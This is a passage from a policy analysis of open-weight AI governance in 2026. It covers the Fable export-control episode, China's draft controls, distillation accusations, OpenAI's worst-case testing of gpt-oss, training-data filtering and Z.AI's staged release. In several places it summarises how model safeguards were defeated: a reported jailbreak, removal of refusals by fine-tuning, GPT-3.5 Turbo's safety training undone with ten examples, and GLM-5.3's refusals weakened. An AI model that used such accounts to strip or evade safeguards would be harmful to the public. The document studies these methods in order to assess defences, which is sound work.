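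Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help to make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders cannot easily judge which account is right.

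The order worked because Anthropic held the weights and could stop both models centrally, so Commerce did not have to find any users. Anthropic also had reasons to cooperate, such as its federal contracts, its planned share listing and the risk of another shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable returned the next day. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Such requests are practical when there are only a few companies to ask. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the order could have stopped the company's own service, but anyone with a copy could have kept running the model.

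The order was also imprecise. Officials wanted to exclude foreigners, but American customers lost access to the models too. Rozenshtein adds that restricting foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

### Whether using a model is an export

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send one without publishing a general rule or waiting for public comments, and it had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal doubts are about what this letter covered.

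American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

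The government could answer that access to a model amounts to release because customers can copy its abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay replies by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the translated version of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to the readable source code that programmers write, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answers a release.

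The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreigners of every nationality. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

The government still had a case. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of technology, with both civilian and military uses, that they exist to govern. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. An individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item, such as equipment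 for cyberattacks. That argument would support requiring a licence for those answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user from every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal question remains unsettled. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights best, but a closed service's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the rules exempt published weights, which go abroad. American export law therefore applies most clearly when a developer sends secret weights abroad, which was not what worried officials in June.

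### China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the draft. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

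The limit on training compute would currently affect nobody. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. The limit on weights covers four Chinese models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

The two limits give such different results because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only a small share of its weights at each step. Training compute depends on the weights in use, not the total. By the usual naming convention, the Qwen model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights in total and 95 billion active at each step. At the common estimate of six operations per active weight for each token, its training would reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens, roughly twelve times as many as DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3.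 The limit on weights therefore covers large Chinese models that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer could design its next model to have just under two trillion weights.

The top-ten limit is the vaguest. The draft mentions measures including overall performance, specialised abilities, number of requests, safety and training efficiency, but does not specify whose rankings count. A mediocre but popular model could qualify on the number of requests alone. Rankings also depend on competitors' releases, so a developer might not know before training whether it will need a licence.

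For a model that meets one of the limits, the draft treats each route to a foreign user differently.

| How the model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or online service | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open release | Licence required, but issued automatically |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese developer runs itself | Licence required, possibly issued automatically |
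| On a foreign company's servers | Licence required |

The third row shows the main difference from American law. The January 2025 rule exempted published models from the controls, whereas the Chinese draft treats publishing a new model above the limits as an export, although the ministry says the developer could go ahead as soon as it files. If officials apply the draft that way, they will stop few open releases, but they will know about each one before it becomes irreversible, and they could later make approval harder to get. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could stop open releases if it wanted to.

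In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam quotes Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI, who is more cautious. Colville thinks that it is unclear what immediate clearance will mean in practice, and that the new paperwork could delay or prevent deals with global cloud companies.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and China does not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the draft limits are not yet law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal on 3 December.

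However, a temporary rule has required exporters of the listed technologies to register their exports since 16 October. The rule covers licensing a technology for use abroad and selling it to a foreign owner. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

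Some developers may already be adjusting to the draft rule. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models after the draft appeared. The link is plausible because the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, but it may have had commercial reasons, since a company earns more from a service when nobody else can run the same model. The draft also gives developers a reason to publish sooner, because anything public before the final rule would be exempt.

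### Legal obstacles to an American ban

A ban could apply to developers who publish weights or to people who download them. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, which Congress has not enacted, took the second approach. It would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China, and critics pointed out that someone who downloaded DeepSeek's model could face up to 20 years in prison. Officials have since considered other restrictions on Chinese models, including licences and liability for the companies that host them.

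The exemption for published information is the least secure of the obstacles, because BIS wrote it into its own regulations and could narrow it. Since 2020, for example, BIS has kept certain computer files for making firearms under export control even after someone posts them online, if a machine can use them directly. It could try to write a comparable exception for the weights of models that meet some threshold of danger. An American developer would then need a licence before publishing them. But export law governs what leaves the country, so it would not stop an American from downloading a Chinese model.

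To restrict downloads, the government would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. A 2019 executive order based on it lets the Commerce Department block technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries, and in 2024 Commerce used that power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Under the Berman Amendment, however, the President may not use the statute to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that amendment when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, including a ban on offering the app for download.

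Whether weights count as informational materials is an open question. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably do, and Legion Legaltech made the same argument in its lawsuit. The counterargument is that nobody can read a file of weights like a book. The file is useful because a computer can run it, which makes it more like a machine part than a film.

The same disagreement arises under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Weights are a harder case than either, since a training program sets them and people cannot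 read them. Still, researchers who publish weights are sharing a scientific result that others can study.

A court might well accept a narrow rule against publishing models that demonstrably help people make biological weapons. A ban on all open weights, or on all Chinese ones, would be much harder to defend, because it would cover millions of harmless uses. Congress could remove the obstacles in export and sanctions law with a new statute, but that statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

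### Existing copies and foreign developers

A lawful ban would still leave copies on private computers and foreign websites. Police could not easily find the private copies, and foreign sites would have no duty to obey. A ban would have more effect on large companies, which obey the law and have visible premises, but the danger generally doesn't come from their use of the models.

An American ban on releases would also bind only American developers. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights the day after the Anthropic order, and promoted it to businesses as usable in any country on their own machines. On 14 June the city government of Rio de Janeiro released a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither release can have been a response to the order, since the models must have been ready or nearly ready beforehand. But customers who lost Fable that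 weekend had alternatives that the US government could not switch off, even if less capable ones.

A ban on publishing weights would achieve more if the American model were well ahead of anything public. Competitors might be only months behind, but software companies could use those months to fix the flaws found with the model.

### The accusations against Moonshot

Some American companies say that Chinese developers are catching up partly by copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had targeted skills such as coding and the use of software tools.

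Anthropic identified the accounts from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and it competes with all three companies. The figures also do not measure how much the copying helped. If each of Moonshot's alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek reported using to train DeepSeek-V3. Such examples can have a much larger effect than their volume suggests, because developers use them late in training to teach particular skills. But they could not have supplied most of the knowledge in a model like Kimi K3.

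Sanctions on Moonshot for distillation would apply to dealings with the company. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, Americans could no longer invest in it, buy its service or pay it for a commercial licence. If Commerce added Moonshot to the list of companies that need special permission to receive American technology, the company would have more trouble buying chips and software. Either measure could hurt Moonshot and deter others, but downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would still work, and someone who runs a free copy may have no dealings with Moonshot. Sanctions would be much easier to enforce against an American host that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue.

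The alleged copying took place through accounts on Anthropic's service, so Anthropic is probably in the best position to prevent it. It can verify customers, limit unusual volumes of requests and close accounts that look coordinated. Once Moonshot publishes a model trained on Anthropic's answers, anything the model learned from them is available to everyone.

### What each side wants

People who want to stop dangerous releases point out that nobody can reverse one. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Their article also quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who expects models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, to reach the point where "it's actually possible to do harm".

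Anthropic objected to the June letter but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. It sells closed models and would gain if the law held back open competitors, but this does not make its argument wrong.

Others prefer targeted controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Possible chokepoints include the transfer of secret weights and the sale of the chips needed to run the largest models. These controls apply to identifiable companies and leave most users alone, but they would do little about a small model that runs on a laptop.

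Many technology companies want weights to stay open. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with partners including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face. The members argue that people who defend computer systems need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own equipment. The Anthropic order had illustrated this a month earlier. A security team that relied on Fable lost it without notice on a Friday evening, while a team with downloaded weights could have kept working. CrowdStrike is also a member, although its researchers reported the attacks that used DeepSeek's model. Shivam points out that Nvidia has a commercial interest, because wider use of open models sells more of its chips.

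### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people move to unofficial tools, foreign providers and illegal supply chains. The authorities then see less, and the risk may not fall. The essay instead recommends monitored cloud services with subsidised access, and safeguards built into chips.

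The evidence from chip smuggling is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers evade export controls, but not how many others gave up or made do with less. Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can seize, so smuggling is better evidence of demand than of how weights would spread.

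The essay also cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. Most of those employees were presumably looking for convenience, and an office rule is much weaker than a criminal law. The survey covered public AI tools in general, many of which are closed services that keep records of their users.

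Neither example measures the effect of a government restricting a model's weights. The best test would compare use before and after such a restriction, including how much use moved to private copies and how capable the substitutes were. The June order does not settle the question because it lasted less than three weeks and covered closed models.

The argument is most convincing for ordinary users, who can switch to a comparable open model in an afternoon. It is weaker for attackers, many of whom already avoid services that keep records. In their case, the quality of the substitute may matter more than whether anyone can monitor its use. If a restriction leaves skilled hackers with a clearly weaker model, it may reduce the damage they do even though the authorities can no longer monitor them. If the substitute is nearly as good, the restriction barely hinders hackers while placing a heavy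 burden on legitimate users.

The essay also objects that keeping weights private does not protect a model's safeguards. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a serious weakness in closed services that offer fine-tuning. But OpenAI could examine the examples customers submit, refuse a job or withdraw the fine-tuned model. A publisher of open weights can do none of this when someone fine-tunes a private copy.

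## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing and hardening a model before release

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. Its researchers trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, compared them with other models, and concluded that releasing the weights would add little risk. A developer can also try to build safeguards into the weights. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked well in small models, but it seems to have done little for gpt-oss. No method of making a finished model resist alteration appears to have survived determined testing by outsiders. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI tried releasing a model in stages, and it later wrote a framework for release decisions with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety.

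### Testing the worst version of the model

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of an open-weight model's safety, because users can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models altered in this way. That figure does not show how many people use such models to cause harm, and some of the models come from ordinary companies. For example, Perplexity, an AI search company, published an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025.

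OpenAI's researchers therefore tested the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they first cut the model's refusal rate almost to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one copy further on biology, with access to web search, and another on problems from hacking competitions. OpenAI did not release either copy.

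The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match.

The researchers interpreted the results using the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both biology and hacking. For biology, the researchers also tested three open models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

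Most of the biology tests were harmless in themselves but measured skills an attacker would also need, such as working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The table combines the results Wallace and colleagues describe with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Altered gpt-oss and o3 | Altered gpt-oss and the open models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
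| Little-known practical knowledge in biology | One point ahead of o3 | Level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Behind o3 | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 | Below the expert benchmark of 54% |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Behind o3 | No clear difference from any of the three | Above the estimated expert score of 20% |
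| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Behind o3 | Clearly ahead of all three | Below the benchmark of 36.4% |
| Professional hacking problems | Three points behind o3 | Not compared | No score |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | No score |

The one-point lead in the first row means little. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and the model card reports results for the released version, with o3 ahead on the same test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

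Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, abandoning promising approaches or guessing, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would have needed 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone privately searching public code for vulnerabilities could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed first.

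OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, the altered version was generally weaker than o3, which was below the High threshold, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below it too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. Second, OpenAI argued that the marginal risk was small. Another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what the public already had.

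### How far the tests support the release

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models in the comparison, and retraining would probably have raised their scores too. The gap between gpt-oss and the others therefore looks larger than it was, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more believable. For hacking, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not measure the marginal risk over other open models. Because o3 and gpt-oss both scored 0% on the simulated networks, that omission probably mattered little in 2025.

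It is harder to know whether OpenAI found the model's limits. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. Their hacking data, for instance, contained no real flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI could measure only what its own staff could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and a published model remains available while other people's tools improve.

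The result also depends on the attacker the developer assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that evaluations often don't specify the attacker, which makes their results hard to compare. He proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. The description would cover technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker's skills and budget, but not how long the attacker could keep trying.

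Testing against an attacker with a million-dollar budget makes sense even for a model that mostly attracts hobbyists and small firms, because the person who alters a model need not be the one who misuses it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which people with no special skill can then download. A test that assumes a well-funded attacker therefore also covers many poorly funded ones.

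OpenAI assessed its own product. It chose most of the tests, set the threshold and made the decision. It invited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method, but they had no power to stop the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One change was a new test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, which the model could not have seen in training.

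Even a better test could not have proved the model safe. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that finds no dangerous ability may not have looked in the right way.

### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI came to see less marginal risk in gpt-oss during the study, although the model had hardly changed. DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model available for comparison when SecureBio did its assessment, and the altered gpt-oss generally beat it. Alibaba then released Qwen 3 Thinking, and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. In the model card, OpenAI cites these results to support its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what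 open models could do.

This is sound reasoning about a single release, but it works less well as a rule for a series of releases.

Suppose that a model scoring 60 on some test could help a novice make a weapon, and that the best public model scores 40. If a regulator allows any release that scores no more than five points above the best public model, four successive releases at 45, 50, 55 and 60 would all pass, and the last would reach the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small steps doesn't bring open models to a high or critical level without anyone having decided to allow it.

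One remedy is an absolute ceiling. In the example, the regulator would refuse any release that scores 60 or above, whatever else was available. Regulators do something similar when they set stricter permit limits for rivers that fail their quality standard. But a ceiling binds only developers within the regulator's reach. Once a foreign company publishes a model that scores 60, continuing to refuse domestic ones has a real downside and a doubtful safety benefit.

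Another remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example by comparing each release with the models that were public on a set date. The American state laws go further and do not let a developer excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to any other foundation model. Both approaches stop the baseline from rising, but they can penalise a release that adds no new risk.

Marginal risk is probably best used as a secondary test, for models above the ceiling, since a model below it is not dangerous enough to withhold. It could justify releasing a model above the ceiling only if the developer showed that equally dangerous weights were already in wide use. Even then, test scores would not be enough to decide. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may differ in how easily people can run or fine-tune them, but they did not account for this in their comparison. A model that needs one graphics card will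 reach more people than a model with the same scores that needs a rack of them.

The baseline has risen a good deal since 2025. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.AI announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and described it as almost as good at advanced coding and security work as the best publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that now repeated OpenAI's marginal comparison for hacking could justify releasing a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

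### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Testing can only inform the decision about whether to release a model. To publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, a developer needs a safeguard that remains in the weights. The most promising such safeguard is applied before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to see what happens when the training text contains little about dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One model's training data was the full text, and the others' was filtered versions of it.

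The filter worked in two steps. A program searched every document for terms from a list related to dangerous biology and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model could then read the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. This second step used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training. For the main phase of training, the researchers dropped every document the word list had flagged, including many harmless ones. In a shorter final phase, they tried both this strict filter and the more selective two-step one.

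The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a standard test of weapons-related biology knowledge. They performed about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps, but they still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. The best safeguards the team had added to finished models failed after less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on harmless text also quickly undid those safeguards, but it didn't undo the effects of filtering. This matters because many users adapt a model for ordinary purposes and don't want to weaken it.

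But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. The European Union would treat someone as the provider of a modified model only if they used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think obtaining good material would be harder. The research dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. Nobody has yet measured how much protection this difficulty gives.

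Filtering leaves another gap, because a model can use information supplied to it even if it never learned that information in training. The team wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered them well when given passages containing the answers. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this ability. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

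O'Brien and colleagues argue that the gap is less serious than it seems, since a person who can find a document can also read it without the model. That is a good argument for a trained biologist, but a novice may be able to find a technical paper and not understand it, and language models are good at explaining difficult texts.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Precise scientific facts tend to come from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Abusive language is widespread, and models trained without it have not reliably become harder to misuse. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a model that had never read about software flaws would be of little use to the people who fix them.

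### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It reused filters from an earlier model to remove some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had helped by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. It should have been weaker if the reduction had worked.

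This does not contradict the results from the smaller models, because the two teams filtered their data differently. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the documents they could identify, while OpenAI kept about half the text in the datasets it reduced. A model that misses one account of a fact may learn it from another. The size of gpt-oss may also have mattered. It has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may need less text to learn the same thing.

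The tests also differed. Multiple-choice questions about particular facts measure fairly directly what a filter removed. OpenAI's tests relied more on troubleshooting laboratory work, which a model may be able to do with ordinary biology that no sensible filter would remove. If so, filtering could remove some dangerous facts and still leave much of the practical help a novice would want.

OpenAI's comparison was also indirect, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that were almost identical apart from the filter, which gives much stronger evidence about the effect of filtering. But their models were weak even for their size, and were trained only until they could answer about half the questions on the biology test. The experiment shows that filtering can work, but not that it works in a model good enough for serious research.

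Better reporting would help explain the difference. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed and how much computing power it used for filtering. Several large developers say they filter for dangerous content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details or explained how it checked the result.

### Training a finished model to resist alteration

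Many models have already learned dangerous material before anyone considers removing it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore harmful behaviour. Some methods try to make the model keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Others, known as "unlearning", try to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself.

Existing methods have done poorly in outside tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers have consistently undone them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner. TAR, a well-known method from 2024, performed poorly when two other groups tested it, and it also made models worse at unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues describe a similar record for unlearning, which tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. Some of the best methods failed after further training on as few as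 ten examples.

Tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is if its designers tried only a few attacks or used settings that happened to suit it. Tse and colleagues warn reviewers about this and say that any estimate of the remaining risk from an open-weight model should carry a wider margin of error than one for a closed service.

By late 2026, no safeguard that developers add after the main training appears to have survived determined independent testing. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such methods promising but hard to make robust. Data filtering has the best record so far, but its strongest figures come from the team that designed the experiment, O'Brien and colleagues, who acknowledge that someone else might find a more effective attack than theirs.

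Two newer ideas would not rely on the model's training alone. The first confines a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model, which the developer leaves out of the release. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. The second encrypts the weights so that they run only on authorised hardware. No one has demonstrated this in a frontier model. If it worked, someone would have to decide whom to authorise, and the model would lose much of what makes open weights useful.

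Imperfect resistance still protects users who would otherwise weaken a model by accident, and it may discourage people with little skill or patience. It does much less against an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access in steps. During the early stages, the developer can still monitor use, fix faults or cancel the next step.

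Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but initially gave access only to trusted partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote its framework with Z.AI, so it is not a detached observer. Z.AI published the weights after about two weeks of what it described as safety evaluation and hardening, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*.

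The delay could help defenders in particular. A security company that receives a model early can look for flaws in its customers' software before attackers have the same tool. Z.AI says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, of which it rated 1,097 as medium or high severity. Even if these figures are right, two weeks is a short time for software developers to confirm and repair that many faults.

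Staging the release did less for the safeguards. Z.AI said it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training remains in a downloaded copy. Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, later reported that it had weakened the published model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

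The licence adds a control that could last longer. Some companies that sell access to GLM-5.3 must pass a security review by Z.AI if their revenue exceeds a set level. This covers large hosts that want to comply with the licence, but it does nothing about private copies.

Two weeks of limited access could have made the release safer if Z.AI was prepared to keep the weights private should the partners find something serious. If it had already decided to publish on a certain date, the partners only got the same model slightly earlier than everyone else. The public accounts do not show which was the case.

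### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for deciding when and how to release the most capable open-weight models. It has four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the developer has to judge |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and what oversight will exist there |
| Threat source | Who might misuse the model or cause an accident with it |
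| Enabling capability | What the model could do after a well-resourced attacker had altered it |
| Societal resilience | How well society could prevent the harm or recover from it |

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next, if defenders used the time to repair software or improve checks on dangerous materials.

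The framework sets a lower threshold for open releases than for closed ones, because publication ends the developer's control over the first two dimensions. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower. They ask developers to judge the four dimensions together, without scoring each one.

A developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs further safeguards and a limited or staged release, perhaps to approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosts, repositories and others to limit the damage.

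Tse and colleagues also recommend outside audits and the most intensive testing for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standard tests for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below them. This could repeat the problem of the rising baseline, since a model well below the frontier in 2027 may be more capable than any model of 2025. The framework limits this problem with fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and periodic reviews in which developers should check whether a series of small increases has changed the threshold.

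Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But Z.AI published that model months before the framework appeared, so the release is not evidence that the company has followed the finished framework. It is unclear whether Z.AI has since applied all of it to a release. The framework is also voluntary, and the developer makes the final judgement about its own model.

### Which of these measures could become law

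The technology-based limits in American water permits depend on treatment shown to work, a reasonable estimate of its cost, and an outflow that an inspector can measure. No measure for open-weight models has equivalents of all three, but some are ready for a more modest rule.

| Measure | What a law could require now | What a full standard would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Test a version without safeguards and give the results to a regulator before release | Agreed tests and a level at which a model fails |
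| Data filtering | Report what was removed and how well it worked | Evidence from large models |
| Tamper-resistant training | Report how the safeguard was tested | A method that survives independent attack |
| Staged release | A minimum period of limited access | Evidence on how long it should last and who should have access |

Worst-case testing is the measure closest to becoming a legal duty. OpenAI has shown that a large developer can do it, and the EU's Code of Practice already expects adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. A rule could require the tests to include a version of the model with its refusals removed. A small developer might not be able to afford the tests, but a public institute could run them if the developer shared the weights in confidence. A regulator would also need the power to delay a release, since otherwise a bad result would lead only to a warning.

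Filtering is inexpensive enough to require, but a law that simply demanded "filtering" would have accepted what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which had no clear effect. Water permits avoid this mistake by limiting what a plant discharges and letting its operator choose the equipment. A comparable rule for models would limit a model's measured knowledge of certain subjects after a fixed amount of retraining. *Deep Ignorance* offers an early version of a test for this, but regulators would need to know that the test works on frontier models and that a good score makes an attack less likely.

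Requiring tamper-resistant training would be premature. Developers would have to add a safeguard that outsiders can probably remove, and the public might trust a model too much because the safeguard met a legal standard.

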